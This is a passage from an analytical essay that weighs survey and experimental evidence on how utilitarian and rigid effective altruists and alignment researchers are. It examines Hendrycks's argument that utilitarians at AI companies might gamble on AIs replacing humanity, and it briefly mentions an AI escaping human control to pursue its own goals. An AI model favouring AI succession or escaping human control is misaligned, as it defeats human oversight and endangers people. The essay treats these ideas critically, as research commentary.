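The remaining four statements on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measure acceptance of instrumental harm. The first is that it is right to harm an innocent person if doing so is a necessary means of helping several others. The second is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more lives are saved. The third is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The fourth is that political oppression should be used for a short period if nothing else will secure people's happiness.

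Effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the controls and 1.18 above the organ donors on acceptance of instrumental harm. If the scores in each group follow equally wide bell curves, the average effective altruist accepts instrumental harm more than about 83% of controls do.

In a random pair of one effective altruist and one control, the effective altruist will be more willing to accept harm about 75% of the time. The difference between their scores averages 0.96, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, because both scores vary. Zero is therefore about 0.68 standard deviations below the average difference (0.96 ÷ 1.41), and about 75% of a bell curve lies above that point. Against an organ donor, the effective altruist will score higher about 80% of the time.

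With samples of this size, the true gap between effective altruists and controls could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations. Law and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they made no prediction about it before collecting the data. Researchers who make many unplanned comparisons will find some differences by luck, but this one is too large for luck to be a serious explanation, at about eight times the error that chance typically produces in such samples.

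The sex ratio doesn't explain the gap either. Even if men scored half a standard deviation higher than women, the larger share of men among the effective altruists would account for only about 0.06 of the gap with controls. Careless respondents could have raised the score slightly, since people who click at random average 4 and most attentive people probably score lower on statements about torture and oppression. If one in ten of the effective altruists had clicked at random and the others averaged 3, the group's average would rise by a tenth of a point.

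Effective altruists could score well above controls on instrumental harm and still disagree with it. Law and colleagues write that effective altruists "endorse" instrumental harm, but the evidence they give in the text is the gap between the groups, and the averages appear only on a graph. For example, if the standard deviation were 1.3 points, the gap would be about 1.25 points. If controls averaged 2.5, effective altruists would average 3.75 and lean slightly towards disagreement, but if controls averaged 3.5, effective altruists would average 4.75 and lean towards agreement. Critics who say that effective altruists accept instrumental harm would be right only in the second case.

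An average can also hide which harms people accept. Many people who are not utilitarians think some civilian deaths are acceptable in a just war, and some deontologists accept overriding rights when hundreds of lives are at stake. Someone who strongly accepts collateral damage and rejects political oppression can have the same score as someone who is undecided about everything. But only the second person is undecided about oppression, which is probably the item that matters most to critics who fear people with grand plans for humanity.

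All four statements describe cases in which more people benefit, and three stipulate that the harm is necessary, which nobody can be sure of in real life. A person can accept the stipulation, answer "yes" as the theory requires, and still refuse ever to trust their own judgement that a particular act of torture would save lives. Law and colleagues suggest that some effective altruists may have used these questions to signal that they are consequentialists, without intending to act on that belief. They also note that their other tasks measured helping, so they can't say whether people with high scores would cause harm. Still, the result is awkward for a movement whose founding texts reject instrumental harm.

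Earlier studies suggest that this attitude is not simply part of being very altruistic. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino and colleagues, 2022) compared 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 58 similar controls. Like the organ donors in Law's study, these donors endorsed impartial beneficence but not instrumental harm. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same researchers worked on both studies and some of the same donors may have taken part in both.

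Many people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge are effective altruists. A study by Matti Wilks and colleagues, described in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), found that pledgers had wider moral circles than other people. According to Law and colleagues, the pledgers also scored higher on impartial beneficence, and there was "some evidence" that they were more accepting of instrumental harm. Law recruited partly through the pledge's Slack workspace, so the two samples may overlap. Still, the second study's similar findings make it less likely that Law's result is specific to one sample.

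In the general population, only a tiny minority score high on both sides of the Oxford scale. People moved by concern for others are often reluctant to harm them. Effective altruists as a group score above average on both, which puts them closer to textbook utilitarianism than either the public or the organ donors. But those averages could come partly from different people, some mainly impartial and others mainly willing to accept harm.

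### Do their choices follow their principles?

In a donation task, participants in Law's study also chose 16 times between a charity that saves lives, such as the Malaria Consortium, and one that improves them, such as the National Caregiving Foundation. The researchers picked one of these choices at random and gave a real dollar to the charity the participant had chosen. In a second task, participants made 27 hypothetical choices between money for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, such as $80 for themselves or $85 for an acquaintance. They also read eight short stories and made moral judgments, such as whether it was acceptable to donate to a UN charity for people abroad instead of helping one friend.

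The table shows how far each group of altruists scored above the controls, in standard deviations, as Law and colleagues report it.

| Task | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the life-saving charity | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Choosing more money for someone else | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Approving of help for strangers over friends | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Effective altruists were not clearly ahead of the organ donors on any of these tasks, and the organ donors were much more generous in the choices between themselves and others. A strict utilitarian who thinks that she and her acquaintance need money equally should always give up $80 so that he can have $85. Effective altruists did this less consistently than the organ donors, who have no theory that requires it. They may have been thinking of how much good the $80 would do if they gave it to a malaria charity, which a utilitarian would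 also have to consider, but nobody asked for their reasons.

In the donation task, effective altruists' belief in impartial beneficence did not predict their choices between real charities, though it did predict their attitudes to altruism. The same was true of the organ donors. If effective altruists had worked out their choices from this principle, those who believed in it most should have chosen the life-saving charity most often. Law and colleagues conclude that a principle doesn't necessarily carry over into behaviour when real money is involved.

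A better explanation seems to be that the scale and the donation task measure different things. Four of the five statements on impartial beneficence are about how much people owe to others, and only one is about favouring people close to you. The donation task required no sacrifice, because the researchers provided the dollar. Someone can think that nobody has a duty to give up a kidney, or even their spare cash, and still prefer to spend the researchers' dollar on saving a life. A person with a strong sense of duty to everyone might choose to help exhausted carers instead, because they think carers have been neglected.

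Statistical limits may also have contributed. Most effective altruists probably agree with impartial beneficence, and when scores are close together, the effects of small differences are hard to detect. A sample of 119 has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one. But it did find that effective altruists with wider moral circles, and those who put more weight on care, chose the life-saving charity more often. Their choices therefore varied enough to be predictable, and concern for those in need predicted them better than agreement with a demanding principle did. This is only slight evidence against the picture of people who calculate from a rule, because the choices required little of participants.

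Among effective altruists, neither impartial beneficence nor the width of their moral circle predicted how much of their income or time they said they gave. How much of their income people give depends on their earnings, debts and children as well as their values, and some members who work at a charity for low pay consider the job their contribution.

### Are the people who work on AI different?

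Law and colleagues don't report separate results for effective altruists who give AI risk top priority. If their sample was like the EA Survey, in which 35% of respondents gave AI risks the top rating, it included about 42 such people. Comparing them with the other 77 would reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation. More articles will use the same data, including one on how participants think about the future, which may be more informative about longtermism.

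The closest evidence is from AE Studio, which gave an updated version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to its samples of alignment researchers and effective altruists. It scored the answers on three broad values: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups put little weight on traditionalism, which fits the low scores for authority, loyalty and purity in Law's study. The effective altruists valued compassion significantly more than the alignment researchers did. Scores for liberty were spread widely around the middle in both groups, but alignment researchers leaned towards it and effective altruists away from it.

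Sex probably explains little of the difference in compassion between effective altruists and alignment researchers. Women were about 30% of the effective altruists and 9% of the alignment researchers, so even if women scored half a standard deviation higher than men, the two groups would differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The alignment researchers also scored lower on a separate questionnaire's measure of agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and sympathy. Politics may explain more of the difference in liberty, since the alignment researchers were much less uniformly progressive.

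AE Studio compared alignment researchers with effective altruists, who may be more compassionate than most people, so its results don't show that alignment researchers are less compassionate than the public. Law found that effective altruists score about the same as the public on care, but the two studies used different questionnaires and samples, so combining their results can't settle the matter. AE Studio's two samples also don't separate effective altruists who worry about AI from those who don't, since an effective altruist who works on AI policy would have been in the EA sample.

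Although the alignment researchers leaned towards liberty, roughly two-thirds of them supported pausing or slowing AI development. Unless nearly all of that support came from those who value liberty less, at least some who value it highly must be willing to limit it when they think the danger is great enough.

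## How utilitarian are they, and how far do they follow the theory?

Effective altruists answer questionnaires about strangers and harm much as utilitarians would, and most also describe themselves as utilitarians or other consequentialists. The EA Survey has asked about moral theory several times, though apparently not since 2019. In the first round, which Hurford and colleagues analysed in 2014, about two-thirds chose a single answer that covered both utilitarianism and consequentialism. That answer was also open to people who only thought the theory captured the most important considerations. One person objected to the combined label because they were a consequentialist but probably not a utilitarian, and the 2015 survey offered the two as separate answers.

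*EA Survey 2017 Series Community Demographics* (Gertsch, 2017) gives the 2015 results on moral views and reports that the 2017 answers were nearly the same. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) reports that 80.7% of respondents chose consequentialism, mostly the utilitarian kind, and that men leaned towards it more than women did.

LessWrong readers and professional philosophers have answered similar questions. The LessWrong figures, from *2022 Survey Results*, cover only 180 people. Few people took the survey that year. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 186 responses to the whole survey in 2022, compared with 3,083 in 2016. The philosophers' figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, published as PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Philosophers could accept more than one theory, so their percentages overlap.

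| | EA Survey 2015 | EA Survey 2019 | LessWrong 2022 | Philosophers 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism of any kind | 69% | 81% | 62% | 31% |
| Utilitarianism | 56% | most of the 81% | – | – |
| Virtue ethics | 5% | 19% together with deontology | 14% | 37% |
| Deontology | 3% | see above | 6% | 32% |
| Other, or no opinion | 22% | not offered | 18% | – |

Effective altruists are more than twice as likely as philosophers to be consequentialists. Deontologists and virtue ethicists are a small minority in the movement.

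The apparent rise in support for consequentialism, from 69% in 2015 to 81% in 2019, probably means little. In 2015, 22% of respondents said they had no opinion or didn't know the terms, whereas the 2019 survey offered a choice of four theories. If the undecided 22% had split evenly between consequentialism and the alternatives, the 2015 figure would have been 80%. The 2019 survey also didn't define the theories, and when a reader asked for definitions, Dullaghan replied that he couldn't speak for how respondents had understood them.

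No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked effective altruists or alignment researchers which moral theory they hold. The closest evidence comes from a set of 2026 polls by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Users of the EA Forum cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or about 96 on each. They disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. A panel of 14 researchers leaned towards thinking that extra work on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering matters more than extra work on existential risk, while the forum's users leaned the other way. The panel was unusual because, by one commenter's count, about five members worked mainly on animals or digital sentience. But if most of the forum's users are consequentialists, as the EA Survey suggests, then they share a moral theory and still disagree about whose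 suffering to work on first.

### One answer for a divided mind

Someone with 40% confidence in utilitarianism, 30% in deontology and 30% in virtue ethics would count as a utilitarian on a survey that allows one answer, just like someone with no doubts. If people pick the theory they find most plausible out of four, their choice shows only that they give it at least 25% confidence. The 2019 result is therefore compatible with an average confidence in consequentialism as low as about 20% (0.807 × 25%) or well above 80%. The true figure is surely nearer the top of that range, but we can't tell from the survey how near.

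Someone unsure which moral theory is true may act differently from someone convinced of one. MacAskill and Ord, two of EA's founders, wrote a book on moral uncertainty with the philosopher Krister Bykvist. One approach they discuss is to weight each theory's verdict by one's confidence in the theory and by how much is at stake according to it. For example, a fundraiser who could raise more money for malaria nets by lying to a donor might be 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. She thinks the lie is worth +10 if utilitarianism is true and −50 if deontology is. Her total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so she tells the truth, even though she finds utilitarianism more plausible. This calculation requires a common scale for comparing wrongs across theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

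The same method can also make people more extreme. Suppose someone is only 5% confident that future people count at all, and thinks that preventing extinction would secure a trillion future lives. By this method, they should treat those lives as equal to 50 billion present ones, six times the number of people now alive. Allowing for moral uncertainty can therefore support ordinary duties when the stakes are modest, but still let the number of lives override them when the stakes are vast. Nobody seems to have surveyed effective altruists on how they divide their confidence among moral views, or how they act on it.

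Some people who call themselves consequentialists live by rules that resemble other moral theories. A LessWrong reader who had voted for consequentialism in an older poll said that it is impossible to calculate everything from first principles, so they used approximations that often looked like deontology or virtue ethics.

Other answers suggest that many effective altruists don't accept all of the theory's standard conclusions. A utilitarian who maximises expected wellbeing should be risk-neutral, but only 37% of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey endorsed being roughly risk-neutral. Even if all of them were consequentialists, they would make up less than half of the 81% who had chosen consequentialism three years earlier.

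A strict utilitarian should also see doing the most good as an obligation. Gertsch found that the share who saw effective altruism purely as an obligation fell significantly between 2015 and 2017, while the share who saw it purely as an opportunity stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because the survey had replaced the answer "both" with "moral duty", and several readers couldn't tell a moral duty from an obligation.

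### The argument of *Suicidal Compassion*

The most detailed recent case that utilitarians endanger humanity comes from inside AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, makes it in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He is concerned with total utilitarianism, in which the aim is the largest sum of wellbeing, as opposed to the highest average. His argument can be set out in six steps:

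1. The right choice is the one that leads to the most total wellbeing, whichever species enjoys it.
2. AIs may become sentient, and their wellbeing would then count.
3. AIs may be able to turn each unit of energy into far more pleasure than humans can, and may become far more numerous.
4. If so, the best outcome devotes all resources to happy AIs, even if this leaves humans with nothing.
5. Many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
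6. If they can't have both guaranteed human survival and a nearly maximal sum of wellbeing, some of them may gamble with human survival.

The third and fourth steps are a new version of an old objection to utilitarianism. Philosophers have long imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that a utilitarian ought to give it all the world's resources. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in a paper on digital minds, call such a being a "super-beneficiary". They describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian could easily accept this, since it gives up at most one ten-thousandth of the achievable total. Hendrycks replies that such a small share shows how little human survival counts in the utilitarian calculation, and that a utilitarian forced to choose between humans and the AIs would still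 choose the AIs.

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, wrote in Salon (2023) that when longtermists warn of "human extinction", they don't simply mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Hendrycks says that researchers at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the danger to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", the danger to humans in particular. If AIs killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds, the hx-risk would have come true but not the x-risk.

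Some effective altruists accept this part of the argument. One EA Forum participant wrote that if a civilisation of AIs outlived us, a pure utilitarian would have to call human extinction incredibly awful, but not awful on a cosmic scale. The same person called the loss of eight billion lives horrifying and didn't want an AI to replace them or anyone else, so they saw what the theory implied but didn't follow it.

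Whether utilitarianism favours letting AIs replace humans depends on how likely the AIs are to be sentient and to have good lives. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter pointed out that AIs might have no wellbeing, or might suffer. Another argued that an AI that had escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, not anyone's wellbeing in particular, though a third thought it might still look after its own very well. While such doubts last, a utilitarian has good reason to keep humans in charge, because waiting to find out loses little by utilitarian standards. Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in colonising space.

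That reply doesn't cover a permanent choice. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control of all aspects of society. If the decision could never be reversed, and there was good evidence that AIs could flourish, a total utilitarian would consider this an enormous loss. Here the theory does conflict with most people's loyalty to their species. But a utilitarian who disagrees with the vote would still have to decide whether to defy it, and weigh the danger of releasing an AI that turns out badly.

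### What is the evidence about people in AI companies?

AI Frontiers offers three kinds of evidence that such people are utilitarians and might gamble: personal ties, quotations and one researcher's estimates.

Anthropic does have ties to effective altruists. Besides the Amodeis' connections with Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, Hendrycks mentions Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on its models' personality and was once married to MacAskill. But a former marriage is poor evidence of anyone's view of population ethics, and a shared house is even weaker evidence. Hendrycks also writes that effective altruists hold the main leadership positions in alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he doesn't name them or say what they believe. If they resembled respondents to the EA Survey, most would be consequentialists. That would give the fifth step some support, but we would still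 know little about the rest of the companies' staff.

The quotations are better evidence about ideas than about AI company employees. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, of the think tank Forethought, has written that a takeover by a human might be worse than one by AIs, though he was comparing AIs with a single human dictator, as Hendrycks acknowledges. Bostrom and Shulman were working out what follows if super-beneficiaries exist. The essay identifies none of these four as an employee of an AI company. It also quotes or cites people from technology companies as favouring succession, such as the former Google chief executive Larry Page, but it puts them under a different heading, "accelerationists", who value intelligence and complexity over wellbeing.

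The only numbers come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the essay, he thinks about 10% of people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than us and to improve the universe, and about 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. The essay doesn't explain how he reached either figure.

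In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), Critch explained why he had earlier estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, were okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based the estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive.

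Such conversations can reveal opinions that people wouldn't put on a form, especially one their employer might see, but they are a bad way to measure how common those opinions are. Critch didn't choose his colleagues at random, and he doesn't report asking each of them the same question or keeping a count. If he spoke to 300 people, 1% would be three and 10% would be thirty, and a written tally would at least have shown which was closer. His 2024 ceiling of 10% covered every motive for accepting extinction, but the two later figures imply a total of 15% unless some people hold both views.

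Critch doesn't blame utilitarianism either. The motives he lists are selfishness or tribalism, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity, a wish to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, romantic love for an AI, and a feeling that AIs are humanity's children. He criticizes effective altruists for neglecting the danger that people will gradually and willingly cede the economy to machines. Hendrycks treats the belief that AIs will be morally superior as utilitarian reasoning, but someone can think that humans are cruel and deserve to be replaced without calculating how much pleasure would result.

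Some people do want AIs to succeed humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". It is unknown how many of these people work at the leading companies, and how many are utilitarians.

Probably no more than about a quarter of effective altruists follow Hendrycks's first four steps and expect them to come true. Anyone who does should agree that most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds, and only 27% of effective altruists surveyed in 2022 agreed. This estimate is very rough, and the share could be higher among those at AI companies, because highly engaged people were more likely to agree. But agreeing is very different from being willing to let humans die, and nobody asked about that.

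Before the AI safety summit of February 2026, some participants said that a permanent loss of human control needn't be an existential catastrophe, as long as human values or preferences kept shaping the future. That is a different standard from maximizing total pleasure. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wanted to pause or slow AI development, which suggests that they weren't eager for AI to replace humans.

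Hendrycks instead recommends his own moral theory. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) bases concern for others on how closely connected one is to them, so a parent may put their child before a stranger. Adelstein replied in a blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, that the theory spreads a fixed amount of concern over all copies of the same mind, so if a vast number of copies of a man were already suffering, creating many more would hardly matter. A commenter on the EA Forum noted that a table in Hendrycks's paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. These objections suggest that utilitarianism is not the only moral formula that is dangerous to follow wherever it leads.

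### Does effective altruism depend on the theory?

In a podcast interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill answered critics by saying that people confuse effective altruism with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. He said that effective altruism means asking how to do the most good with one's time or money. He accepted that people may also give for other reasons, such as to repay a school that helped them.

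Effective altruism doesn't logically require utilitarianism, since deontologists can also want their spare money to do the most good. The EA Forum post *Just say no to utilitarianism* argues that some of the movement's methods make sense only to utilitarians, such as comparing policies by disability-adjusted life years, which combine early death and poor health in one number. That claim is too strong, because Britain's health service uses a similar measure to decide which drugs to buy and still respects its patients' rights.

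Alice Crary's objection in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what members call themselves. She argues that the idea of "the most good" assumes we can rank outcomes from a detached point of view. In the tradition she prefers, a good person sometimes acts to make others better off and sometimes to give people what they are owed. On that view, someone who rightly repays a debt hasn't settled for a worse result. An effective altruist could reply that they compare outcomes only when deciding where to give, and otherwise do what they owe people. Checking whether members keep to that limit would take evidence of how they behave, not just how they describe themselves in surveys.

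The movement's own texts set limits on what good ends can justify. *Effective altruism and utilitarianism*, on the EA Forum, finds "strong intuitive force" in the view that good ends don't justify dishonesty, cruelty or theft. It adds that many consequentialists accept at least a rule of thumb against such acts, and warns that effective altruists aren't immune to behaving badly.

A rule of thumb is weaker than a real constraint. A deontologist who refuses to steal will refuse even when theft would clearly do more good. A consequentialist follows the rule because theft usually turns out badly and people are good at fooling themselves about the exceptions. She will act like the deontologist as long as she distrusts her own calculations, but not once she becomes sure that a particular case is an exception. Effective altruists are more accepting of instrumental harm than average, which suggests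 that many would allow exceptions in principle, but the questions used to measure this stipulated that the harm would achieve its purpose.

People's stated moral theories also may not predict how they behave. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust's *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these matters but didn't behave clearly better on any. Effective altruists may well be more consistent, since nearly half of them eat no meat and many give away a tenth of their income. But such self-denial doesn't show that they would harm others because a theory required it.

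### What can one fraudster show?

Sam Bankman-Fried is the standard example of an effective altruist who followed utilitarianism a long way. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) lists him first among the reasons for calling the movement a dangerous cult, and recalls that he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012, long before he was rich.

There is good evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried thought like a utilitarian. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with one technical caveat, that he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 22% higher, but the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Most effective altruists would presumably stop well before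 that, since few call themselves risk-neutral. In the same interview, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he rejected any of utilitarianism's implications, and he declined to name any.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified at his trial that he had called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in the theory. She was a former girlfriend who had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to help them, but her account fits what he said in public. But he told a Vox reporter after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later disputed how people had read the remark. He may have stolen because it seemed likely to do more good than harm, or because he was losing money and hoped to win it back, and justified this to himself as serving the greater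 good.

Sam Bankman-Fried's case can't show how common such reasoning is, partly because it isn't clear whom to compare him with. He is a rare exception among the several thousand people engaged with effective altruism, but one fraudster is a large fraction of the handful of them who have ever controlled billions of dollars of other people's money. The cryptocurrency business also had many other fraudsters. Alex Mashinsky of Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs also went to prison for frauds that collapsed in 2022, and neither had any known connection with the movement.

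If Ellison's testimony is accurate, Bankman-Fried knew the usual utilitarian arguments for keeping to the rules and had decided that they didn't work. His case alone would then refute a claim that an effective altruist could have made before 2022, that no serious utilitarian would commit a large fraud because the damage to trust would so obviously outweigh the gains.

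## Do they have an inflexible thinking style?

Psychologists have questionnaires and puzzles that might show how flexibly people think, which surveys of which moral theories people accept don't show. Some effective altruists have taken these tests, though mostly in studies with other purposes. Alignment researchers have taken far fewer of them.

### Two personality surveys that disagree

Psychologists often describe personality using five broad traits, the "Big Five". Openness is an interest in new ideas and experiences, and conscientiousness means being organised and reliable. Extraverts are sociable and energetic, agreeable people are warm and cooperative, and people high in neuroticism are prone to worry and low moods. Low openness comes closest to rigidity, since people who score low tend to prefer routine and tradition, but the two are not the same.

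The EA Survey included a short personality questionnaire in 2018, and AE Studio used a different one in early 2024. Their results seem to conflict on how respondents compare with the general public.

| | EA Survey, 2018 | AE Studio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 1,500 effective altruists | about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers |
| Compared with | people of the same sex and similar age | one sample, apparently all from Brazil |
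| Neuroticism | men lower | both groups higher |
| Conscientiousness | younger men and older women higher | both groups higher |
| Openness | no clear difference reported | both groups higher |
| Extraversion | no clear difference reported | both groups higher |
| Agreeableness | no clear difference reported | only effective altruists higher |

The comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict. Personality scores vary with age and sex, and the EA Survey's analysts allowed for this. AE Studio took its "general population" averages from the paper that tested its questionnaire. If Brazilians answer such questions differently from Americans and Europeans, AE Studio may have measured a difference between countries.

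That can't be the whole explanation, because the two sets of effective altruists also described themselves differently. AE Studio's respondents scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than the EA Survey's. Wording explains some of this. The EA Survey used only two items for each trait, and one of the agreeableness items was "critical, quarrelsome". Many effective altruists said this described them, even though they also tended to call themselves sympathetic and warm. AE Studio's questionnaire had no such item, so a kind person who enjoys an argument would have scored as more agreeable on it.

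AE Studio also aimed to recruit people who were actively working on a cause. To see whether this mattered, the EA Survey's analysts looked at the roughly 250 people in their 2018 data who volunteered for more than five hours a week. These people were, if anything, slightly less neurotic than the other respondents, so greater involvement doesn't explain AE Studio's result. A change in the community also seems unlikely to explain it, since the sex ratio was almost the same in 2024 as in 2018 and the median age had risen by only three years.

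The most trustworthy finding is that men in the EA Survey were less neurotic than other men of their age, by almost 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 40. If one man in that age range were picked at random from each group, the effective altruist would be the less neurotic one about 61% of the time. Both surveys also showed signs of higher conscientiousness, but in the EA Survey the gap for men in their twenties was less than 0.2 standard deviations. AE Studio's comparison between its own two samples doesn't depend on the Brazilian comparison, because both groups took the same questionnaire. Judging by its test statistics, the effective altruists were about a third of a standard deviation more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers. The only evidence for higher openness and extraversion is the Brazilian comparison.

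AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. The better evidence on neuroticism suggests the opposite, at least for men in EA. Personality also had little to do with which causes people favoured in 2018, though those who leaned towards longtermist causes were slightly less likely to say they try to see things from other people's point of view.

Neither survey found low openness in effective altruists, and AE Studio didn't find it in alignment researchers. This is only mild evidence against rigidity, because someone who loves new ideas may still never let those ideas change their ethical views.

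### Measures of open-mindedness

More direct evidence comes from two studies of altruists. Law and colleagues gave several reasoning tests to the same effective altruists, organ donors and members of the public who answered their moral questionnaires. *Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) compared Giving What We Can pledgers with other people from the same countries. Kara-Yakoubian reports that there were 294 pledgers and 240 people in the comparison group.

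| Measure | What a high score means | Law's effective altruists | Pledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Enjoys difficult thinking | higher | higher |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Resists a tempting wrong answer | higher | – |
| Heuristics-and-biases problems | Avoids common errors of judgement | higher | – |
| Self-rated reasoning | Considers themselves logical | no clear difference | – |
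| Actively open-minded thinking | Is willing to revise beliefs in the light of evidence | no clear difference | higher |

The most consistent finding is that effective altruists enjoy thinking. Respondents to the 2018 EA Survey also scored well above samples of Americans and Britons on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. The larger share of men in the movement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But people who enjoy thinking may still use it mainly to defend what they already believe.

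The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check their first answer. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Effective altruists did better than the public on this test, but people who read about cognitive biases for pleasure are especially likely to have seen the puzzle, and anyone who remembers the answer doesn't need to reflect. Effective altruists also did better on the heuristics-and-biases problems, where the same worry applies, and they had more education than the controls. Organ donors did worse than the public on the Cognitive Reflection Test but better on the heuristics-and-biases problems, so neither score purely measures how carefully someone thinks.

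Actively open-minded thinking is the measure that most directly tests the charge of rigidity, and the two studies' results on it differ, which may be due to sample size. If effective altruists scored a quarter of a standard deviation above other people, a study as large as *Who gives?* would detect the gap about 80% of the time, and one as large as Law's about 55% of the time. The pledgers' comparison group was matched only on country, so differences in education or income could also explain the pledgers' higher score. Effective altruists are probably about as open-minded as other people by this measure, or somewhat more so.

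Neither study found that effective altruists scored below the public, so neither suggests that they are unusually inflexible. But the scores are self-reported, and effective altruists admire open-mindedness, which should have led them to rate themselves higher. The lack of a clear difference in Law's study is therefore a little surprising.

Law and colleagues found that effective altruists who scored higher on open-minded thinking reported giving less of their income and time. This could mean that the most devoted members are the least willing to change their minds. Law and colleagues suggest instead that people who reason more may think harder about what else they could do with the money. Careless respondents could also produce this pattern, because someone who clicks at random will get a middling score for open-mindedness and may enter an implausibly large donation. But in the 2018 EA Survey,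 people who were more open to experience were also less likely to have donated, and those who did gave smaller amounts. Researchers should test the link between devotion and closed-mindedness using donation records instead of self-reports.

Effective altruists don't seem to optimise everything, although some critics say they turn ethics into an optimisation problem. Pledgers scored lower than other people on a scale of "maximising", which means wanting the best option even when a good one is available. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The average maximising score in the 2018 EA Survey was 3.47, close to the 3.52 in a sample of American adults. The questions are mostly about people's personal standards and choices, so someone could score low and still insist on finding the best charity.

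Nobody seems to have published scores for effective altruists or rationalists on a standard test of dogmatism, or of the need for quick and certain answers. There also seems to be no experiment in which they judged evidence for and against their own position. Their good scores on reasoning tests are a poor substitute, because a 2013 review by the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that intelligence does little to stop people favouring their own side. For alignment researchers, there don't even seem to be published scores on actively open-minded thinking.

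### Reasoning and empathy

Another version of the complaint is that effective altruists can follow a theory so strictly because they don't feel much for the people it affects. Law's organ donors reported more concern for people in trouble than the public did, understood their own emotions better and had fewer psychopathic traits. The effective altruists didn't differ clearly from the public on any of these measures, though their scores tended to be slightly lower.

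They did worse than the public at identifying emotions in written statements, but the pledgers in *Who gives?* were better than other people at recognising fearful faces. One task uses words and the other pictures, so both results could be right, but together they don't support a general claim that effective altruists misread feelings. Respondents to the 2018 EA Survey scored lower on empathic concern than samples of American undergraduates. Men usually score lower than women on that scale, which may explain much of the gap.

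Empathy also seems to matter inside the movement. Among effective altruists in Law's study, the more empathic ones approved more of helping strangers over friends, gave up more money for other people and chose the life-saving charity more often. These correlations held when the researchers took reasoning ability into account. They don't show that empathy caused the choices, but they fit badly with the idea that effective altruists help strangers by suppressing their feelings. If that were true, the least empathic members should have been the keenest to help.

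### Does autism explain it?

Some people who find effective altruists rigid attribute this to autism. Autistic people differ from others in how they communicate and interact, and many have intense interests or a strong liking for routine. Autism could explain rigid moral reasoning in EA only if it were unusually common there and autistic people reasoned more rigidly about morality than others do.

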